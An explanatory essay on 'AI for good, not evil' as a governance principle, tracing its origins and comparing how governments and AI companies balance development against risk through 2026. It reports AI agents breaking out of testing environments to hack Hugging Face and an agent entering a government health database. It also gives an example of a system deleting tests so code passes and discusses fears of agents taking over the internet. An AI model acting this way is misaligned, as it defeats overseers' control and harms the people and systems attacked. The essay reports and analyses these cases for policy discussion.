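# Balancing AI development against its risks: "AI for good, not evil" as a principle of governance

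## What does it mean to say that AI should be used for good and not for evil?

"AI for good" is the idea that people should use artificial intelligence (AI) for socially beneficial ends, such as treating diseases or forecasting floods, and not for harmful ones. The United Nations, charities and technology companies also use the phrase as a label for projects and policies with those aims. AI here means computer systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, or that produce text, images and software. The core of such a system is a model, a program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data. Many recent models are general-purpose, so the same one can tutor a pupil in chemistry, write computer code and draft a letter to a landlord.

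Nobody fixes the purpose of a general-purpose model in advance, so politicians and executives tend to talk about AI in terms of its uses. They usually add that their country or company must develop it quickly, and that someone must manage the risks. The principle that AI should be used for good and not for evil is hard to disagree with, because almost nobody defends evil uses. But it is much less clear what governments and companies should permit, require or forbid under that principle, partly because it usually contains two different claims.

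### The use claim and the balance claim

Saying that AI should be used for good and not for evil can express two claims. The use claim is that what matters is whether people put AI to good or evil uses. On this view, the technology itself is neither good nor bad, and responsibility lies with the people who use it. The balance claim is that societies must weigh promoting AI against limiting its risks. More safety may mean giving up some speed or some benefit, and somebody has to decide how much.

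"Harnessing AI for good and realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks," President Joe Biden wrote in an executive order (a directive to US government agencies) published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Read alone, the sentence suggests that good uses and low risk go together. But a few paragraphs later, Biden promised to address the risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits, which implies that addressing the risks may reduce the benefits to some extent.

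A person can accept the use claim without the balance claim, or the balance claim without the use claim. A model that helps scientists design proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, could help a drug company develop medicines, but it might also help a poisoner design a toxin. One biologist might see the model as a kind of microscope and argue that the law should punish anyone who makes a toxin, but that there is no reason to hold back the model. This biologist accepts the use claim but not the balance claim, because on this view there is nothing to balance.

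Someone can make the balance claim without making the use claim. Even if every customer were a hospital laboratory with good intentions, a safety officer could still worry that the model will propose a protein that sets off a dangerous immune reaction, or that laboratories racing to be first will skip some of their tests. The officer might accept a slower release in exchange for more testing.

The two claims also lead to different policies. A regulator who accepts only the use claim will monitor the developer's customers. One who starts from the balance claim will also monitor the developer, including how fast and how widely it releases the model. The claims are compatible, and many leaders hold both, but someone who hears only that AI must serve good ends can't tell which policy to expect.

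### Where the phrase comes from

The best-known predecessor of the phrase is Google's motto, "Don't be evil." Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included the motto in the *Founders' IPO Letter* to investors when the company first sold shares to the public in 2004. They explained that Google would do good things for the world even if that meant giving up some short-term gains. They also made the motto fairly specific. Google would not accept payment for placing a site in its search results, and it would label advertisements clearly, much as a well-run newspaper does.

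Within Google, the motto came to apply to more than search results. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive at the time of the letter, later recalled thinking it was "the stupidest rule ever", because there was no book about evil except perhaps the Bible. He changed his mind after a meeting about an advertising product, when an engineer banged on the table and called the plan evil. The discussion stopped, and the project eventually did too. "So it did work," Schmidt concluded in an interview quoted by Neowin, a technology news site. Schmidt had good reason to tell this story, but it suggests how a vague motto can have an effect: it gave an employee standing to object in front of colleagues who roughly agreed about what was wrong.

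That shared sense did not last. In 2019 Google fired three software engineers who had organised colleagues against controversial projects, including work for the US border agency. The company accused them of breaking its data security policies, which they denied. Connecticut Public's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* (2021) reports that they sued in 2021, arguing that the motto was part of their contract because it appeared in the conduct rules they had signed. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms and could interpret this one, and that the motto "must have meaning" if Google could fire people for failing to live up to it. The parties settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no ruling on what "evil" meant.

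By then the language of good and evil had moved from internet companies to AI. The founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced in December 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected within days. In an article excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), he asked, "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" OpenAI kept the aim in its 2018 Charter, which defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company also promised to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

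OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting humanity has changed less than the wording around it. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the company's successive filings and found that in 2024 it cut a statement of several sentences down to one, which changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026) connected the cut with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business. That one sentence does not show that the company dropped safety as a goal. In a newer statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) wrote that the company still needs to make safe systems. He also foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some "empowerment" of its users for more "resilience" against new dangers, which is the company's way of saying that AI development must be balanced against its risks. Both this statement and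 the Charter, which Euronews (2026) compared, promise to benefit all of humanity.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in June 2017 and has made it an annual meeting. The summit was founded to find uses of AI that could help with global problems, and the 2018 meeting produced 35 project proposals. Later work has covered health, natural disasters and road safety. In this setting, "for good" is a way of choosing which projects to support, and does not require anyone to decide which projects should be stopped.

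Governments adopted the language at the highest level in the autumn of 2023. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. Two days later, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that AI should be designed, developed, deployed and used safely "for the good of all", and they wanted its opportunities "to be used for good and for all". The first statement goes well beyond the claim about use, since it also covers design and development. China, which also signed, had included its own phrase, *zhineng xiangshan*, roughly "intelligence directed toward good", in its Global AI Governance Initiative that October.

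"Don't be evil" was one company's promise about its own conduct, so an employee or a customer could at least argue that the company had broken it. The later phrase "AI for good" expresses a hope about what everyone will do with a technology, so it is much harder to say who has fallen short of it.

### The terms that the debate depends on

The engineers' lawsuit depended on the difference between a principle and a rule. A *principle*, such as "drive carefully", is a general aim that does not itself settle which acts are allowed. A *rule* states what someone must or must not do, under which conditions, and the consequence of breaking it. For example, drivers who exceed 30 miles an hour on this street pay a fine. To *operationalise* a principle is to turn it into rules, measurements and procedures that people can follow and check. For careful driving, someone has to set the speed limit, put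 up the sign, test the speed camera and hear the appeals.

Company documents often mix principles and rules. OpenAI's commitment in its Charter to benefit everyone is a principle. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This promise is much closer to a rule because it specifies an actor, an act and a condition. It lacks only a consequence for OpenAI if the company breaks it.

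Google moved in the other direction, replacing a list of forbidden uses with a balance claim. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports, from screenshots of the old page, that Google's AI principles had included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with weapons on it. Google removed the list in February 2025, along with a vow about surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the accompanying post, *Responsible AI*, Google undertook to assess in each case whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". An outsider could check a weapons contract against the old list, but would need to know how Google weighed the benefits and risks to check it against the new test.

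*Dual use* is the property of a capability that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in both fertilizer and bombs. The protein model has the same property, and Biden's order attempted to define it for AI in general. A "dual-use foundation model" was a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of adjustable numbers, that performed very well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses. The definition therefore departed from a pure use claim, because it depended on what a model could do, whatever anyone intended to do with it. President Donald Trump revoked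 the order in January 2025, but "dual use" is still the usual term.

AI can lead to harm in several ways, including misuse and misalignment. *Misuse* is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a grandchild's voice and phones the grandparents to ask for money. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. For example, a programmer asks a system to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests. The governments at Bletchley recognised both when they wrote of "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

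*Structural harm* is less familiar. It arises when many people or organisations adopt AI or compete over it, though none of them intends the result. For example, job applicants may use a chatbot to send out hundreds of applications each, and employers may respond with software that discards most of them unread. Hiring then gets worse for both sides, even though each is acting sensibly.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the Bletchley Declaration, the definition refers to models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". As newer models overtake older ones, a policy for frontier models therefore covers a different set of products each year.

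An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse to serve a user, but a developer that publishes them cannot take them back once people have copied them. OpenAI hesitated in 2019 over releasing the weights of an early language model, GPT-2, and Altman now calls that worry misplaced. He seems to be right about GPT-2, but that is little evidence about a far more capable model, which its developer would be just as unable to take back.

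### Why so many people can agree to it

The slogan "AI for good, not evil" is appealing partly because it is short and can be understood without technical knowledge. It also covers both the harms people have reason to fear, such as fraud, cyberattacks and new weapons, and the benefits they have reason to want, such as better medicines. Sometimes both can come from the same model.

Rival governments can also endorse the phrase. The United States, China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil all joined the Bletchley Declaration without having to resolve their disagreements about free speech, surveillance and the proper use of force. The declaration allows each of them to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Agreement on a common aim is still useful because it can lead governments to share research and test results. The signatories also resolved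 to support an international network for scientific work on the safety of frontier models.

A phrase that everyone can endorse, such as "AI for good", may oblige nobody to change what they do. An official who buys a surveillance system can describe it as good for public safety, and a company that releases a powerful model early can point to the patients it may help. Both can endorse the phrase sincerely. To find out whether they have committed themselves to anything, we have to ask which systems they would now refuse to build, sell or use, and who could hold them to it.

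## How do governments describe the balance?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Leaders who talk about AI usually promise both its benefits and protection from its risks, so their stated aims sound similar. Asking what would make each of them choose restraint over speed helps tell their positions apart.

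By that September the choice had become real. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

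### The United States

President Trump responded the next day in Ireland, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he named none. He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

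Trump soon became more dismissive. On Truth Social, he called the threat to human existence a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not "stifle growth" in it. He said the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in". But he also said that his government would watch AI closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

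In November Trump sounded more flexible. He told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided that they did not leave America in "a deep second position". He claimed that China imposed no such limits. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that he had left the level of those safeguards unclear. Taken literally, the word "deep" suggests he could accept rules that set the country back a few months, but one word in an interview is weak evidence for that.

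Trump was also wrong about China, which does place some restrictions on AI. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum on Chinese technology policy, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that China concentrates on the safety of AI applications and places modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath them. Those requirements may well be too weak.

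In these remarks, Trump made restraint conditional on China's position in the race. He did not name any dangerous ability or accident that would justify slowing down by itself. Still, his administration has held AI back in particular cases. Roytburg reports that it stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November it also tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The administration seems willing to use government power against particular companies and rivals, while it resists general rules, especially any that other countries would help to write.

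### Does winning the race manage the risk?

Trump also suggested that winning would itself help to address the risks. He did not explain how, but one serious argument is that several countries can build powerful AI, so a country that stops does not stop the others. The leading country will have the best tools for defending itself, for example by finding flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and the most influence over the standards that others adopt. If the United States slowed down and China did not, similar systems would arrive anyway, under a government that American voters cannot remove. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but called losing the edge over China a national security threat. If losing is the main danger, developing AI quickly reduces risk, and there is much less to balance.

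This argument works best for misuse by a rival. If Americans fear that another government will attack their power grid with AI, it helps them to have better AI than that government. The argument works less well for misalignment, because a system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous whichever country built it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, an American company, came from one of the leading American AI companies, and being ahead of China did nothing to prevent the attack.

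A race also leaves less time for safeguards. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and needs four months to test a new model properly. It can finish the tests and still release first. If the rival speeds up and cuts the lead to two months, the American developer must either shorten its testing or give up first place, and the rival has even less reason to pause for its own tests. Both countries may end up with less safety than either wanted, although each had a sensible reason to hurry. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use some of it for testing, but Trump said he wanted to keep the lead.

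Defenders of the race reasonably reply that slowing down gains time only if the rival slows down too, and a government that promised to do so might carry on in secret. The United States would then lose its lead without gaining much safety. The strength of this reply depends on whether governments can check each other's AI development, which is why so many proposals for international agreements include verification.

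The reply also assumes that China would refuse limits, or would cheat on them. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position may be sincere, or it may just be easy to take while the United States is certain to refuse. The United States could find out which is true by making an offer.

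Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race, thinks countries need not wait for such a deal. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls on every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A government with no frontier models of its own could still put pressure on a developer by excluding it from a large market. But a country acting alone would give up useful products at once, while most of the extra safety would depend on others following.

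### China

President Xi Jinping set out China's position on 17 July 2026 at the opening of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said the meeting was about promoting AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He wanted countries to encourage open-source development and spread AI through industry. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

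In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. China has long made this complaint, and American restrictions have cut it off from some advanced technology, as Ng and Chan reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). So Xi was asking governments to take more precautions against AI while easing those aimed at China. An American official could reply that the two kinds of precaution are connected, since a rival would need the best chips to build dangerous systems.

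Xi's premier, Li Qiang, had treated the balance as an open question at the same conference a year earlier. He said that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Xi instead compared AI to a fine horse that gallops "with both speed and stability". If China can have both in full, as the comparison suggests, its government does not have to say which would give way.

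Xi spoke more openly about the dangers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that he referred to "loss of control", apparently for the first time about AI specifically. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves as well as the ways people use them. But Arcesati warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Lu argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while their own models lagged behind, and that this changed because those models are now close to the frontier.

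China's support for open source will probably show how far the concern goes. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is released, so a government that wants every powerful system under control has a reason to stop some releases. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks Xi is not ready to give up open source, partly because the popularity of Chinese models abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. Xi did not say what would lead him to block a model. The clearest sign of restraint would be if Beijing held back a model that was popular, profitable and dangerous.

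Xi's main institutional offer to other countries was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI-powered weather warning system. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Early typhoon warnings may be more useful to a country with no frontier laboratory than a declaration about superintelligence. But Xi did not mention giving WAICO any power to inspect a model or halt its development, and Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance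 organisations have not been especially successful.

Four months later, China hosted the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States. On 19 November they adopted two texts, which Xinhua announced in *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) and *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). The second title presents jobs and prosperity as the purpose of the technology. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said members had reached an important consensus on AI after discussing its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to AsiaOne.

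Deployment and application both come after a system is built, so Chen's phrase is close to a pure claim about use. That may help explain why the two competitors could agree on it one day after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Xi himself emphasized growth in Shenzhen. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he urged business leaders to deepen cooperation in AI and turn innovation into economic growth. Earlier, in Shanghai, he had devoted a separate section to the need for control.

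### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

These positions clashed most sharply at the UN Security Council. France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called a meeting on AI and international security, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in computer security, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

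Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The dangers he named were catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, report incidents through a shared system, and promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

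Altman, one of three company heads who also spoke, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That was a clearer condition for holding back than most governments offered. He asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

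Amodei began with benefits, describing a newly discovered molecular machine that might be useful in gene therapy. He then made three requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked countries to start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked them to build ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments. Finally, he asked them to adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security. The request for verification addresses the defenders' worry about cheating, but it does not settle whether verification could work.

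Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the July attack on his company. He feared the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He therefore wanted less secrecy, including a requirement to share the full record of what an agent did, and wider use of open-source tools. He also warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive policy. His proposal is in tension with Altman's and Amodei's concern about misuse, because attackers can use open-source tools too.

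Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the executives' warnings. He argued that the companies were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, Miliband also said that countries could gain the enormous benefits of AI only with regulation in place. He thus treats safety as a condition of the benefits, whereas Trump treats regulation mainly as a burden.

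Barrot set the most demanding test of the day, saying that companies must develop AI's capabilities no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks grows. If developers and governments took this literally, a laboratory that could not explain how its newest model behaved would have to wait until it could. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and urged countries to write common rules within the UN. The comparison makes the earlier period look slightly better than it was, since countries agreed the main nuclear treaties only after several of them had the bomb.

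Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all of this. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, before Amodei's essay, he had told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving opinion piece.

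China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to give equal weight to development and security and to direct AI toward good. He also warned them against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and enabling powers that seek "digital hegemony", and he recommended open-source models. Fu shared France's wish for international cooperation, Delangue's preference for openness and the American objection to outsiders choosing a country's technology. Russia's deputy ambassador took up only the last of these positions. He agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each state should choose its own controls.

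Three days later, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought such steps were important. The two governments had agreed to a small part of what the executives and Bengio had asked for, but only with each other and outside the UN. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An incident channel can stop a crisis from getting worse, but it is used only after something has gone wrong. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods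 of verification and independent oversight when he addressed the Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Britain and France outside the Council

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which 58 countries supported. By July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was warning governments not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting, according to *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026).

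The British government uses the phrase "for good" broadly. On 22 September, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) that Andy Burnham would make the case for "harnessing AI for good" at the UN. In the same press release, it celebrated the firing of a torpedo from an undersea drone and announced a military partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Burnham sees no contradiction, because he counts deterring enemies as a good use of AI. A pacifist would disagree, and so might a government being deterred.

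In October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. He promised to legislate wherever necessary, but he emphasized expertise within government just as much, especially in the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models.

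Burnham then came closer than the other leaders to naming a point at which AI development becomes unacceptable. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He called this a tipping point and said that humans must always retain control. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office lists in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

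- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm".

An inspector could test for the first three, at least partly. The fourth repeats the slogan, with science and medicine as examples of good and "bad actors" as the people to keep out. Burnham did not say what Britain would do if a company went past the tipping point. The government could refuse the company access to the British market, but it has little direct power over a laboratory in California.

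France has the opposite difficulty, because Barrot's test would sometimes require developers to wait, while President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that the race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses without depending on "a handful of private actors". Building models and auditing them can fit together, since the engineers who build models are often best able to inspect them. But the two aims would conflict if a French model were ready for release before anyone could assess it properly, and neither Barrot nor Macron has said what France would do then.

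### The European Union and India

The European Union has put more of its answer into law than the other governments discussed here. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and it prohibits some uses outright, whatever the EU's competitors do. The EU also backed the Paris appeal that Britain and the United States refused. Some European governments have acted on their own on the newer question of how to treat systems that their developers might not control. Aguirre's institute reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. This is probably the initiative that Roytburg describes as a call from mostly European leaders for binding safety measures, which the United States and China did not support. The declaration shows where much of Europe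 is heading, but it is not an EU position, since Norway is not a member.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, following Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and France's AI Action Summit in Paris. The emphasis of the titles had moved from preventing harm toward producing results. India's motto for the meeting was a Sanskrit phrase that means roughly "welfare for all, happiness for all". From this point of view, the most prominent risk is that most of the world will miss the benefits. India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, also include the principle of "innovation over restraint", under which people who want to slow a project down have to justify doing so. India has kept its diplomatic options open, supporting the Paris appeal that Washington rejected but also joining Washington's Pax Silica.

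The table compares the six positions. Where a government has not named a body to set the limit, the last column gives the one its policy implies.

| Government | Stated aim | Risk it names | Limit it accepts | Body it trusts to set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep the lead in AI, safely and responsibly | Falling behind China | Guardrails that do not leave it in "a deep second position" | The US government |
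| China | AI "for good", with shared prosperity and common security | Abuse, loss of control, and security policies that shut countries out | AI stays under human control, with no stated trigger for slowing down | National governments, with roles for the UN and WAICO |
| United Kingdom | AI as "a force for good, not harm" | AI that improves itself beyond human control, and attacks by "bad actors" | Humans can step in, and independent experts can check developers | Elected governments through the G20, with advice from the AI Security Institute |
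| France | Make the most of AI's potential and build its own capacity | Capabilities that outrun understanding, and dependence on a few companies | Capabilities advance no faster than the ability to control them | Countries acting together within the UN |
| European Union | "Human-centric and trustworthy" AI | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Legal bans on some uses | EU lawmakers and regulators |
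| India | Welfare for all | Exclusion from the benefits | Restraint where someone has made the case for it | The Indian government |

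## How do AI companies describe it, and what do their interests add?

An AI company can simply decide to hold back a frontier model, while a government usually has to persuade or force the company to do it. Executives who warn about the dangers of AI therefore have to explain why they keep building it, and their explanation has changed. In 2023 they mostly stressed how much the world would lose by stopping. By the autumn of 2026, several were asking governments to slow the whole industry down.

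### The benefits are too large to give up

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that AGI could speed up the world economy and help people make new scientific discoveries. It also warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption to society. OpenAI considered the upside so great that it did not believe it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". It said that society and AGI's developers would have to figure out how to get it right.

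The claim that stopping AI development is impossible needs a different argument from the claim that it is undesirable. Stopping might be impossible because other developers would carry on, and undesirable because people would lose the benefits. OpenAI gave the size of the benefits as its reason. That is a good reason to think stopping is undesirable, but it does little to show that stopping is impossible, except that larger benefits tempt more people to cheat on a ban.

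The word "forever" also makes the position easier to defend. A world that halted AGI research for five years would lose only five years of benefits. Those years could still matter enormously. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Anyone who counts the patients who would die during a delay should also count the people whom a hurried system might harm, and we cannot infer which number is larger from the size of the benefits.

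OpenAI proposed to manage the speed of AI development by releasing weaker systems first. It could then learn from how people used them, and governments would have time to write rules. It promised to change this plan significantly if the balance between the upsides and downsides of release shifted. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might one day have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

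Gradual release is a sensible way to find faults that users will notice and developers can repair. It also suits a company that sells access to its models, because releasing products serves both its safety plan and its sales plan. But it does less about dangers that appear before release, such as the agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Everyone shares the responsibility

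OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter that the Silicon Valley investment firm SV Angel organised in 2024. The letter now has 701 signatories. They expect AI to matter as much as the printing press or electricity, and they call it "our collective responsibility" to maximise its benefits and mitigate its risks. They give five examples of benefits, including AI tutors and help with medical diagnosis, but name no risks or methods for reducing them.

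Responsibility for AI is shared to some extent. OpenAI can't decide how a school uses an AI tutor, and a hospital has to check the diagnoses it acts on. But a teacher can only stop using a model, while its developer can test it before release, delay it or keep its weights private. The signatories did not say which of these steps a developer should take, so no signatory could break the promise.

Many of the companies added a line about themselves that reads like a short mission statement. Microsoft says it builds tools that "empower others to achieve more", and Meta says it wants to advance AI and "connect the world". Replit, which makes software for programmers, expects AI to improve nearly everything "despite the manageable challenges it represents". Amodei's website instead describes Anthropic as dedicated to building AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe".

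Anthropic's statement is easier to check than OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, because engineers can at least partly test whether a developer can steer a model and understand what happens inside it. But a dictator might also want a steerable model, and OpenAI's mission at least addresses who should benefit.

### Companies should slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing or staging AI development so that safeguards can keep up. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee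 Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

The signatories included some company leaders. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the companies' recent dealings with regulators might explain it. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities.

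When the head of an AI company asks a government to slow that company down, the usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that tests for longer loses customers to one that doesn't, so competing companies, like rival countries, may all hurry even if they would all rather wait. A government can change the outcome by making every company wait.

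The heads of the three best-known laboratories had moved toward supporting regulation by then. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan that month. The three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed on the US government's role.

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in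 damage.

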